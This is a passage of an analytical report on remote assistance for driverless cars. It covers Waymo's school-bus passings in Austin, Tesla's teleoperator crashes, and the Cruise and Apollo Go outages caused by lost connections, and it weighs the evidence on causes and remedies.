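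### Why the fix could not prevent the wrong answer

The ADS was already yielding to the bus when a second rule overrode the one that made it yield. To remedy the defect, Waymo changed the order of the two rules.

On January 12 the ADS had stopped but had not determined whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The agent's "No" removed the reason to wait. Under the repaired rule, a car stays where it is for a bus with active signals, but the rule has no effect once the ADS has accepted that there is no such bus. The new order of rules therefore seems unlikely to have helped, although this is an inference from the two documents, since Waymo has not published its code.

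The recall report does not mention remote assistance. It refers to "other enhancements" around school buses without describing them, and these may have included better recognition of bus signals. Better recognition would help indirectly, because the cars would be uncertain less often and send agents fewer questions. Preventing the error directly would require changing the wording of the question, the images that agents receive, their training, or what the ADS does after a "No".

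The two failures also spread differently. Every car running a defective release can repeat the same mistake at any bus stop, and one update can fix them all. A remote agent's wrong answer affects one car at a time, but another agent can make the same mistake the next morning, and updating the cars' driving rules won't correct that agent. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". He had a point about the software defect, since a ticket mailed to Waymo changed nothing in the cars until the company changed the code.

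### Counting the passings

Press counts of Waymo vehicles passing school buses in Austin range from 19 to 25, mostly because they were made on different days. The district's November 20 letter, the firmest starting point, lists 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the footage of these 19 from August 19 to November 14, 2025.

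By January 14, 2026, the district had counted 24 passings and said the latest was on January 12, so that was the one involving the wrong answer. In March, Pickford put the number of tickets at 25. That fits if the extra ticket was for a January 14 passing that the NTSB mentions, which involved a bus on a special-needs route. If each ticket stands for one passing, the March 25 passing brings the total to 26.

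| Dates | Passings in Austin | Cause on record |
|---|---|---|
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | 19 | Software defect in at most 12, none published for the rest |
| November 15, 2025, to January 11, 2026 | 4 | None published |
| January 12, 2026 | 1 | Wrong answer from a remote agent, accepted by the ADS |
| January 14, 2026 | 1 | None published |
| March 25, 2026 | 1 | None published |

Waymo did not give the location of its 12 citations, and some may have come from outside Austin, so they account for at most 12 of the first 19 passings. At least seven have no published explanation. Some may have happened before the faulty release reached most cars. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, said that some Waymo cars did not stop before approaching the bus, which doesn't seem to fit the account of a car that yields and then proceeds.

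A few published figures don't fit this sequence. Education Week (2026) puts the district's count at 23 when the NTSB opened its investigation on January 23, one fewer than the district had already announced. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) was still using 19 in November 2026. Processing delays may explain some of the discrepancies. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* explains that a contractor, BusPatrol, filters the footage before district police review it and mail a citation to the vehicle's owner.

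Austin's total is high partly because all 519 of the school district's buses carry cameras. Schools in Atlanta recorded six passings, but Koopman notes that reports there depended on people seeing them happen. Waymo cars may well have passed buses in other cities without anybody recording it.

The cameras also record a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year by all drivers, or about 194 a week over a school year of about 36 weeks. Waymo's 1.5 a week would be less than 1% of that. Waymo's rate would match other drivers' only if about one in every 130 vehicles meeting those buses were a Waymo, which seems a high share for one robotaxi fleet in a large city. By Koopman's own rough estimate, Waymo's record here might be ten times worse than that of human drivers.

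Waymo told Axios that it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The two claims cover different periods, so both could be true. Settling the matter would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encounter, a figure NHTSA requested in December 2025.

### Did the software fix work?

The evidence most often cited against Waymo's fix is weak, because some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. Waymo sent the district a letter on November 5 saying that software updates were in place, but the rollout only began that day and didn't end until November 17. The district recorded five more passings between the letter and November 14, and concluded that the updates were not working. Those passings do show that Waymo gave its assurance too early.

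A Waymo car's pass of a school bus on December 1 is better evidence, because every affected car had the update by then. A district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* said the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car went by. The record does not show whether the old defect had survived, the ADS had made a new error, or a remote agent had given a wrong answer.

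In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses of different makes, which Waymo used to test two of its cars for four hours. Hafezizadeh said there were two or three more violations after the tests.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified came after November 17, 2025, the day the rollout ended. It will look for the causes of these later incidents and assess the remedy. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that the agency is keeping the total confidential.

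NHTSA's statement is surprising given the public figures. In Austin, 19 of the 26 known passings came before the fix and seven after. Even if all six Atlanta passings came after the fix, the totals would be 19 before and 13 after. So either NHTSA counted incidents that aren't public, or it left out many of the early ones in Austin. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency's summary lists only eight citations from the Austin district.

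Even if most of the incidents came after the fix, that would not prove the fix had failed. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA's later period runs for nearly a year, though that includes a summer vacation. More importantly, the later incidents may have causes that the fix was never meant to address, as with the wrong answer on January 12.

Waymo says it has significantly improved its cars' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging in Austin, where cameras would probably have caught repeated violations, but it is weaker evidence in cities where a citation depends on a witness.

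### Could the car have rejected the answer?

Some companies promise more than others about their vehicles' ability to reject bad advice. In a letter quoted by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Zoox said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said only that its ADS can reject suggestions when it deems this appropriate.

An ADS gets information about its surroundings only from its own sensors and from people. When the sensor data can't settle a question, the ADS has little to check an agent's answer against.

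An example with invented figures shows how little. Suppose the ADS puts the chance that the bus has active signals at 60%, and suppose agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to

0.6 × 0.01 / (0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.99) ≈ 1.5%.

A "No" from remote assistance almost settles whether the signals are active. Active signals would remain the likelier possibility only if the ADS had put their probability above 99% beforehand, and at that level there would be little need to request guidance.

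But an ADS can act on the less likely possibility if ignoring it could do much more harm. Waiting unnecessarily delays the car and annoys the drivers behind it, whereas wrongly passing a loading bus risks hitting a child. If Waymo treated wrongly passing the bus as 100 times worse than waiting unnecessarily, the car should keep waiting whenever the chance of active signals exceeded about 1%. At 1.5%, it would stay where it was despite the agent's "No".

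That would be safer, but it would make a single answer almost useless in doubtful cases, and the car might stand in the road until the bus left. A second agent could help. In the same example, two independent "No" answers would reduce the chance to about 0.015%. The second answer would add much less if both agents saw the same blocked or blurry image, since they would tend to make the same mistake. Each extra answer also takes up an agent's time, which was scarce during the San Francisco blackout.

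The ADS had another chance to catch the error as the Waymo car moved closer and its view of the bus changed. The stop arms were still extended when the car drove by. The NTSB has not reported whether the ADS failed to detect them even then, or detected them but gave the agent's answer more weight. The second would be the more troubling design fault, because the ADS would have relied on an old answer despite newer evidence against it.

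The companies' assurance is probably sound for imminent collisions, though January 12 did not test this, since nobody was reported in the car's path. Waymo similarly wrote in its recall report that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while its cars drove past school buses. But drivers have to stop for school buses because a child may step out from out of view, and sensors can't see through a bus either. In one of the November passings, a Waymo car drove by while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

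The assurance does not hold as a general promise that an ADS will disregard false information. One incident is enough to disprove it, but not to establish how often it fails.

### Licenses and latency

Markey's office said the agent might have made the mistake because they lacked a U.S. driver's license or because a slow connection gave them outdated information. The facts now on record make both explanations unlikely.

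Markey's office was worried about licenses because Waymo requires agents at its centers abroad, who make up half of its remote assistance staff, to hold a local license rather than an American one. The agent who answered "No" was in Michigan, so that policy did not apply, though the NTSB has not said whether this person had a U.S. license. The question also required little knowledge of traffic law. It was about what was in front of the car, and someone who had never driven in the United States could have answered it correctly with a clear picture and a little training.

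The Waymo car was standing still and the bus stayed in place with its arms out, so a picture delayed by a quarter of a second would have shown essentially the same scene as a live one. Waymo's median delays would have some effect in a moving car. At 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, a car covers about 8 feet in the 150 milliseconds Waymo reports for its American centers and 13 feet in the 250 milliseconds it reports for those abroad.

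A median does not describe the worst connections, and nobody has published the delay on this call. Delay alone could have caused the error only if the agent saw the bus as it was before its signals came on, which would take a lag of seconds rather than milliseconds. A poor connection could more plausibly have done harm by degrading the picture.

Waymo's reply to NHTSA shows that the agency asked about the location of any remote assistance and any latency in a separate incident, in which a car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. NHTSA's December letter about school buses had not asked about either.

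The third question from Markey's office was why the vehicle followed unsafe guidance at all, and it looks far more promising than the other two. People will sometimes misread a camera image regardless of where they work or what license they hold. A better connection would not have helped the ADS handle a wrong answer given with confidence.

### A coned-off lane in Chandler, 2021

Waymo had acknowledged a wrong answer nearly five years earlier. In May 2021 one of its driverless minivans was carrying Joel Johnson, who regularly filmed his rides, through Chandler, Arizona. It stopped at a lane closed for roadwork with traffic cones, partly blocking the road. Waymo sent a roadside crew, but the car drove off as the crew arrived and later stopped again. A worker eventually got in and drove Johnson the rest of the way.

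Waymo said afterward that the car had detected an unusual situation and requested help, and acknowledged that its remote team had then given the car incorrect guidance. This made it hard for the car to resume its route. Waymo did not say exactly what the guidance was, so it is unclear whether the agent misjudged which lane was closed, which way the car could go around the cones, or something else.

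The mistake in Chandler concerned the layout of the road, which an ADS can partly check with its own sensors. It can detect a cone on a suggested path and avoid hitting it, but that doesn't show the car where else to go. Bad route advice can therefore leave a car stranded, as it did here, blocking the road and delaying its passenger. In Austin, by contrast, the lane ahead was clear, and the wrong answer removed the car's only reason to stay stopped.

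### A red light in San Francisco, 2024

The other earlier case more closely resembles the Austin incident. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco reportedly entered an intersection against a red light after an instruction from a remote agent, and a moped rider fell. The agent apparently misread or overlooked the traffic signal. Like the stop arms in Austin, the red light required the car to stop but did not physically block it, so a check for obstacles would not necessarily have caught the error.

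The danger arose because other people reasonably expected the vehicle to stay stopped. A rider with a green light assumes that cross traffic will not move, and a child boarding a school bus assumes that cars will wait. An ADS may detect a clear road when it starts to move and still endanger someone who arrives a second later.

The evidence is thinner than in Austin. No federal investigator has published a timeline of the car's request, what the agent saw and when the light changed. The instruction came before the fall but didn't necessarily cause it, since a moped can also go down because of a slippery surface or rider error. The timing makes a connection likely, and the remote agent's contribution to the fall is best classed as inferred.

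## Crashes while a remote operator was driving

In the cases so far, remote staff gave advice and the ADS did the driving. Tesla also lets its remote staff drive a car themselves as a last resort. By the summer of 2026, it had reported three crashes in which a car hit something while remote staff were driving, two in Austin and one in Houston. The remote contribution is established in all three because Tesla described it in its reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. However, Tesla is almost the only source for what happened, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that such data may be incomplete or unverified.

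### A fence, a barricade and a tree stump

In July 2025, soon after Tesla opened its Austin service, one of its Model Ys stopped on the right side of a street, and the automated driving system would not move it forward. The safety monitor in the car asked the remote team for help. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (O'Kane, 2026) quotes Tesla's account: the teleoperator took control, "gradually increased vehicle speed", turned toward the left side of the street, and drove "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence". The car was going 8 mph and had no passengers, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

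The next crash was in January 2026. In NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), Tesla wrote that the ADS was driving straight along an Austin street when the monitor asked for help with navigation. A teleoperator took over once the ADS had stopped, continued straight, and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the front-left fender and tire. There were no passengers, and Tesla reported no injury. The monitor may have asked for help because of the construction, but Tesla did not say so.

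NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026) describes the Houston crash, which happened in May 2026. The car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While remote staff were getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope. The operator kept driving and hit a "hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. Tesla reported property damage but no injury, and no passenger was aboard. Tesla did not mention a monitor or say who had asked for help, so the request probably came from the automated driving system.

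Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* notes that the Houston report was the first of Tesla's 22 ADS crash reports to list a remote operator as the driver. In the January report, Tesla entered "None" in that field, although the report's narrative describes a teleoperator driving.

In all three crashes, the car had stopped, a remote operator took over, and the car hit a fixed object at low speed. Electrek describes the pattern as an ADS that gets stuck and a human who then crashes the car. That description fits the July crash best. In January, the car was apparently still moving when the monitor asked for help, so the ADS may not have been stuck.

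Remote drives that go well don't produce crash reports, so every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision by definition, though Electrek also finds this notable. Tesla has not disclosed how many remote drives go well, so nobody outside the company can work out a failure rate.

### The injury and the monitor's seat

Electrek lists the July crash as causing a minor injury without hospitalization, and *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes* identifies the injured person as the safety monitor, who had asked for help. O'Kane does not mention the injury.

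It is less clear where the monitor sat. O'Kane and Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* put the monitor behind the wheel in both Austin crashes. Tesla's January narrative describes the monitor only as "present". Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis Failing To Adhere To Basic Austin Traffic* (2025) described the observers at launch as sitting in the front seat, which could mean the driver's or the passenger's.

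Where the monitors sat matters because a monitor behind the wheel could have braked or driven the car past the obstacle without remote help. It would be odd for someone in that seat to ask a teleoperator to steer, which suggests the monitors sat on the passenger side. The "None" in the driver field of the January report also fits this, but it is weak evidence because the teleoperator was not listed there either.

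### Possible causes

Tesla's reports describe what the operators did but not why. Several explanations fit the record, but it confirms none of them.

A limited view fits the Houston crash best, since Tesla described the stump as hidden. Someone in the car might have missed it too, but could have got out to look before driving over the grass. In the January crash, the car's front-left corner was damaged, so the operator may have misjudged the clearance on that side, which is hard to judge through cameras. The report gives the time as 03:44, so it was also dark if that is local time.

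It is less clear how a poor view could hide both a curb and a fence. A driver in the car would at least have felt the wheels hit the curb, but Electrek notes that a remote operator has no physical feel for the vehicle.

Delay is another possible cause. Tesla did not give the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey an average or worst-case figure for its delay. At 300 milliseconds, the delay that research has linked to danger in remote driving, a car going 9 mph moves about 4 feet before the operator sees where it was, which could turn a near miss into a scraped fender. At 2 mph the car moves less than a foot, so an ordinary delay explains little about the collision with the stump.

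The July crash happened within weeks of the launch, when operators had little experience with the live service, and unfamiliar controls may have contributed. Tesla says its operators train in the classroom and behind the wheel, practice on simulated cases, and need a team lead's approval before they start. It has not said how much of their training time they spend steering a real car remotely.

None of the three cars had passengers waiting inside, and a speed that "gradually increased" doesn't sound like a rush, though a remote operator might hurry whenever a stopped car is in the way.

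Tesla probably knows more than it has published. The company told Markey that it logs all remote actions, audits selected sessions every week, and reviews the remote assistance data when it analyzes a crash. It also takes operators off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. It has not said whether it took any operators off duty after these crashes.

### The 10 mph limit

Tesla set out its rules for remote driving in a letter to Markey dated March 26, 2026. Operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and only if the ADS grants them access. The software then caps the speed at 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct control starts only when the vehicle is stationary, with limited acceleration, after checks on the connection and the vehicle's health.

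Operators are supposed to try every other option before driving a car remotely. They can change the car's destination or a point on its route, reboot a system, or "nudge" the car a short distance forward or back.

The cap reduces the harm a mistake can do. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so at 10 mph it has one ninth of the energy it would have at 30. People nearby also have more time to get out of the way. Because remote driving starts from a standstill, the operator never has to take over a car in the middle of a turn or in moving traffic.

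Tesla's 10 mph cap doesn't stop an operator from steering the wrong way. All three crashes happened below that speed, although Tesla has not said whether the cap already applied in July 2025. And 10 mph is not especially slow in a tight space. If an operator needs one second to react and the connection adds 0.3 seconds, a car at 9 mph travels about 17 feet before it starts to brake, which is more than its own length. The Austin car that hit the fence had first climbed a curb, and a car going 8 mph can badly hurt a pedestrian on the other side.

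When a remote agent only gives advice, the ADS still checks for obstacles. That check did not help with the school bus in Austin, but it should normally keep a car from driving into a fence. When a teleoperator drives, the steering command goes to the wheels without a second check that the path is safe. The ADS decides whether to hand over control, but the safeguards Tesla lists after that cover only speed, acceleration, the connection and the state of the car, not obstacles. Any obstacle check the cars may have had failed to prevent three collisions.

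Tesla argues that a remote driver can promptly move a badly placed car, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. This could have helped during the San Francisco blackout, when clearing some of the cars in the way of ambulances and fire engines would have been worth a scraped fender. The argument is much weaker for an empty car on a dead-end residential road, which could probably have waited for someone to fetch it.

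Electrek compares the Houston recovery with Waymo's tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder, but that tool uses fixed steering angles, which would be little help in a dead end. Waymo has accepted that some cars will stay stuck until a crew arrives.

### How the crash narratives became public

For most of a year, the public could not have known that teleoperators were driving in the two Austin crashes, because Tesla marked the narrative of every crash report as confidential business information. Electrek reports that no other ADS operator did this. Tesla argued that publishing the narratives would cause it "financial harm" because competitors could use them to judge its progress.

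That left outsiders with little more than a count of crashes. In *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, published in February, Grzelewski (2026) reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and put this at nearly four times the rate for human drivers. The figure did not separate crashes in which other people ran into the cars from one in which Tesla's remote staff drove a car into a barricade.

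Markey's second question to the companies, which Aurora reprinted in its reply, asked for details of any crash in which remote assistance had played "a causal or contributory role". Both Austin crashes had already happened when Tesla replied, but Tesla did not answer the question in its letter. Near the end, it declined to answer parts of "other inquiries", saying the answers would reveal trade secrets. A few days later, Markey's office criticized Tesla's remote driving in its report but did not mention any crashes.

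In mid-May 2026, the narratives of all 17 crashes that Tesla had reported by then appeared in NHTSA's data. O'Kane could not establish why Tesla had stopped redacting them. The updated January report has a submission date of March 2026, so the company may have lifted the redaction about two months before anyone noticed.

Electrek concluded from the narratives that most of the 17 crashes were not the fault of Tesla's system, but its own list supports this only narrowly. In eight crashes, another road user ran into the Tesla, which was standing still in six of them. In a ninth, a dog ran into the car. In the remaining eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a chain, a utility pole or a parked tow truck. A teleoperator was driving in two of those eight.

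Teleoperators therefore account for a quarter of the collisions with stationary objects, though Tesla says they drive only in rare cases. This isn't a fair comparison with the ADS, because operators take over where the ADS is already having difficulty. A better comparison would be with an employee who walks up to the same stuck cars and drives them away, but nobody has published figures for that.

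### Later crashes and the response

The number has since grown. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), an analyst's newsletter of November 24, counts five crashes in NHTSA's data in which a teleoperator was driving. In four, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. The narrative of the other gives no reason for the takeover.

Tesla's reporting appears to have improved. Motorhead found that two of the five reports, presumably the two from Austin, don't list a remote operator in the driver field. Tesla still recorded its ADS as "verified engaged" in all five. It may have had a legitimate reason, since the Standing General Order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was in use. But anyone who sorts the data by that field will attribute the remote operators' mistakes to the ADS.

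Motorhead also looked at more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 and found none in which a remote operator was driving. This is expected, because both companies rule out remote driving. Their remote staff's mistakes affect the cars in other ways, so the finding doesn't show that these staff make fewer mistakes.

Remote driving has become more demanding because there may no longer be anyone in the car to warn a teleoperator who is heading for a fence. Tesla began taking safety monitors out of its cars on January 22, 2026, and its driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September.

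Tesla has not announced any change to its remote driving in response to the crashes. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that "making sure things are completely safe" was the main limit on expanding the service, and called the company "very cautious", as O'Kane reports. On March 31, Senator Edward J. Markey urged NHTSA in a letter to investigate the whole industry's remote assistance operations (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). By early December, no regulator had publicly opened an investigation into Tesla's remote driving or ordered the company to change it.

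## Vehicles that lost contact with support

If a car loses its connection to remote staff, it may stop in traffic, and they cannot see, advise or move it. The best-documented cases involve Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that took its driverless cars off the road after a crash in October 2023. The largest case involves Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. At least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan one evening in March 2026.

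### How a connection fails

A request for help goes from the car's modem to a mobile carrier's mast, through the carrier's network to the company's servers, and on to an agent's screen. The answer comes back the same way. A break anywhere along this path leaves the car with no reply and little indication of where the break occurred.

The ADS can't immediately tell a dead link from a slow one, so it needs a time limit after which it treats the link as lost. Many vehicles are designed to seek a minimal risk condition at that point. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey interprets this design as covering long delays as well as complete interruptions.

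The effect of a lost connection depends on what the car was doing. A car driving in ordinary traffic doesn't need remote guidance and may be able to continue or pull over. If it stops in its lane because its software requires a connection, the lost connection caused the stop. If the car was already stopped, waiting for remote guidance about a blocked lane, the lost connection only keeps it there until the connection returns or someone comes to retrieve it. Staff may not know where to send that person, because they normally receive the car's position over the same connection.

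Police may not be able to help either, because the authorization they need to drive a Waymo car manually may have to come through the failed connection.

The number of cars affected depends on where the connection fails. A broken modem cuts off one car, which a crew can deal with. An overloaded mobile network can cut off every car in a district, along with the passengers' phones. If the company's central servers fail, all the cars that rely on them lose contact at about the same moment, however good the mobile signal is. A retrieval team meant for a few cars a night may then have dozens to collect.

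### Cruise's outages of May and June 2022

On the evening of May 18, 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), which draws on internal documents, reports that the cars sat stopped in the street while staff could not see where they were or talk to the riders inside. Staff also could not access the system that let remote operators steer stopped cars to the side of the road.

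The remote steering system was meant for cars stuck in a lane. It could help a car whose automated driving system (ADS) could not handle a situation, but only if the connection still worked, so it was no use in an outage that stopped a whole fleet.

Cruise's spokesperson, Tiffany Testo, gave a milder account, saying the cars "were able to move over" using fallback systems. Both accounts could be partly true if some cars found room to pull over and others didn't. Testo did not answer WIRED's questions about several incidents in which Cruise cars had stopped in traffic.

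The same month, a Cruise employee warned the CPUC in an anonymous letter that the company lost contact with its cars "with regularity". The employee wrote that this blocked traffic and could hinder emergency vehicles, and that sometimes only a tow truck could recover a car. The CPUC would not say whether it had replied to the letter or taken it into account. The CPUC gave Cruise permission to charge for rides a little over two weeks after the May outage.

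On the night of June 28, 2022, nearly 60 Cruise cars became disabled over a 90-minute period after they lost contact with a company server, according to internal messages seen by WIRED. The worst jam was at the corner of Gough and Fulton Streets. In the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise driverless cars blocked traffic for hours Tuesday night* (2022), Sean Sinha, a bouncer at a bar on Gough, described watching Cruise cars come down Gough from about 10 p.m., turn onto Fulton and stop, until there were more than 20. They blocked two of Gough's three southbound lanes. The first Cruise employee arrived after about 20 minutes, and staff moved the cars by hand until after midnight.

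In a filing to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) reported 13 cars on Gough Street. Sinha may also have counted the cars on Fulton Street.

Around midnight near Golden Gate Park, Calvin Hu pulled up behind two stationary Cruise cars, with a third beside them, and then found several more stopped behind. Hu escaped by driving over the curbs of the median. A paratransit bus, which carries people with disabilities, was stuck in the same jam.

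Cruise said publicly only that an "issue" had made some of its vehicles "cluster together". According to the city's filing, Cruise attributed the failure to connectivity problems between the cars and their remote advisors. Together, the filing and the internal messages establish that lost contact caused the June outage. Sinha saw the cars arrive one after another, so some may have been able to drive but were blocked by the cars in front.

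Bryant Walker Smith told WIRED that losing contact might violate Cruise's permits, because the California DMV required companies to certify that a remote employee had a two-way link with each driverless car and its passengers. The DMV said it would meet with Cruise but did not say what the outage might mean for the permits.

NHTSA later asked what Cruise had done to prevent a repeat. In March 2023, GM and Cruise listed technical and operational improvements and said that no cluster of a similar scale had occurred since June 2022. The largest cluster in city records from September 2022 to March 2023 had six cars, which is consistent with that statement. But the city recorded clusters of eight or more cars on both May 11 and May 12, 2023.

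The records don't give causes, so it is unclear whether the improvements had failed. Records of most other stalls from this period don't give causes either. SFMTA's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) counts 92 unplanned stops that people reported between late May and the end of 2022. Most involved Cruise cars, and about 15% involved several cars at once. On September 23, for example, five Cruise cars on Mission Street held up a bus for at least 13 minutes. A lost connection could explain such a cluster, but so could one car whose software couldn't handle the situation, with the others stuck behind it. Remote guidance has not been shown to have contributed.

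### Cruise's changing account of North Beach, 2023

On August 10, 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise and Waymo to run paid services around the clock in San Francisco. The next night, about ten Cruise cars stopped in North Beach, a neighborhood with narrow streets.

Cruise first blamed Outside Lands, a music festival in Golden Gate Park, saying that "wireless bandwidth constraints" had delayed its connection to the cars. The Truth About Cars' *San Francisco Traffic Stands Still After Cruise AVs Stall in North Beach* quotes a message from Cruise's government affairs manager, Lauren Wilson, to Supervisor Aaron Peskin. Wilson believed the festival had affected mobile data service and therefore the remote advisors' ability to route cars.

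The San Francisco Chronicle's *Cruise blames Outside Lands for driverless car traffic fiasco in San Francisco* (2023) reports that police confirmed the connectivity problem and linked it to the crowds. It isn't clear how the police knew this, and they may have been repeating what Cruise had told them. The carriers don't appear to have commented. The explanation is also weakened by distance, since a crowd mostly overloads nearby cell towers and the festival was about four miles from North Beach.

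Five days later, Cruise changed its account, telling KTVU (*Outside Lands not to blame*, 2023) that a pedestrian had deliberately interfered with one car, which then stopped and waited for a remote advisor. More people came into contact with the car, prolonging the delay, and other Cruise cars that were picking up or dropping off riders queued behind it. The cars started moving again after about 15 minutes. According to the city's filing, Cruise said the bandwidth problem had affected a different series of incidents, which happened as festivalgoers were leaving the park.

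If the revised account is right, a lost connection did not cause the cars in North Beach to stop and may not have delayed their recovery. Near the park, the slow connection did hamper recovery. Cruise said that huge crowds had made it hard for its cars to maneuver there and that remote advisors might normally have moved them more quickly. Because of the slow connection and the crowds, field crews had to move several of the cars. Fortune (2023) reports that a police officer drove one stalled Cruise car out of the way but could not take control of the others, and that the street had to be closed.

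City officials doubted the new explanation. The North Beach cars had stopped on both Grant Avenue and Vallejo Street, and the officials could not see from the videos how one person touching one car would have caused both backups.

There may also have been too few agents. SFist (2023) reproduces a social media post by someone who heard on a radio scanner that all of Cruise's agents were busy and that the response in North Beach would be delayed. If so, this would have been a case of overload, as in the blackout of December 2025. The post is weak, secondhand evidence, but it is consistent with Cruise's statement that the first car was waiting for an advisor.

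Peskin thought the revision changed little, because Cruise admitted that its remote assistants couldn't communicate with the cars in time to move them. That is a fair answer to anyone who was stuck on Grant Avenue, but the right remedy depends on the cause, since a better connection doesn't help if no agent is free to use it. Cruise's statement establishes that a slow connection contributed to the problem near the park. In North Beach, a slow connection is at best an inferred cause, and Cruise now denies it.

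Lost contact may also have caused the Waymo stalls after the July 4, 2026 fireworks, but this is unproven. In the passages of his letter that Barmann quotes, Mayor Lurie wrote that the cars had "struggled to navigate growing volumes" of traffic and pedestrians, and did not mention lost contact.

### The Wuhan outage of March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global (2026). Traffic and transport officials and Apollo Go staff responded. A traffic police officer said in a video that at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, 2026). Some reports put the number in the hundreds, but the officer's figure is the firmest available.

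These cars stopped in more dangerous places than Cruise's had. Gioino (2026) reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads and that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Others stopped in the main lanes of the Third Ring expressway, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) reports that videos showed other vehicles running into the back of some of the stopped cars. Police said nobody was hurt.

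The word "trapped" needs some qualification, because the officer quoted by Reuters said the doors could be opened but some passengers were hesitant to get out. That seems sensible on an elevated road at night with traffic going past.

Passengers could open the door or call the police, but they got little help from Apollo Go. The app still showed their trips as running normally, and for long periods they couldn't get through to customer service. A customer service representative reached by reporters claimed to know nothing of a wider malfunction and could look into a problem only with a vehicle number, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

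The police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said they were still investigating. That phrase could mean a fault in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service told local media about "network abnormalities", but Baidu had not officially explained the cause. Experts cited by the Internet Info Agency thought a break in the communication links was the most likely cause. ChinaEVHome's *Baidu-Backed Apollo Go Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Road in Wuhan After System Fault* (2026) connects the stoppage with a "minimal risk" self-check. If so, the cars stopped as designed, but this explanation leaves open what triggered the check.

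The circumstances seem to fit a failure of the central system best. A hundred cars would not develop separate faults on the same evening. A general failure of Wuhan's mobile networks also seems unlikely, because people were calling the police and posting videos. The app display is consistent with a central failure too, since an app that gets no new data from a car may keep showing the last status it received. Apollo Go was operating in 22 cities by October 2025, but the reports describe stalls only in Wuhan, so the fault probably lay in something that served only that city.

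A faulty software or map update could also have stopped many cars at once without any loss of contact. The claim that a lost link caused the stops in Wuhan and made them last so long is therefore an inference. Officials don't seem to have issued a final finding.

### Using several mobile carriers

GM and Cruise told NHTSA that the Origin, a planned vehicle without manual controls, would have SIM cards from all three major American carriers. Using several carriers protects well against a fault at one of them, but much less well against a crowd, whose phones will load all three networks at once.

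Suppose, for illustration, that a car uses three carriers and each is unusable 1% of the time. If they fail independently, all three are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth, of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year. If instead half of each carrier's bad time comes from big events that overwhelm all three together, the car has no connection for about 0.5% of the time, or roughly 44 hours a year, and those hours would fall when the streets were fullest.

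San Francisco suggested in its filing that the August 2023 festival may have caused Cruise's connectivity features to fail. This follows only if Cruise's first explanation was right. GM and Cruise described those features for the Origin, but the cars on the street that night were an earlier model that may have had different equipment.

### Backup servers

Extra carriers don't help when the company's own servers stop responding, as happened in June 2022. That requires a second, independent set of servers that can take over, because a shared power supply, database or software update could bring down both sets. In May 2022, Cruise's system for rescuing stopped cars was unavailable during the same outage that had stopped them.

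There is hardly any public evidence on how well backup servers work for robotaxis. It isn't clear whether Cruise's improvements after June 2022 included them, and Baidu has not described any change to its servers after Wuhan. The public doesn't notice outages that backups prevent, so the known cases make backups look less effective than they are.

### Enough autonomy to leave the lane

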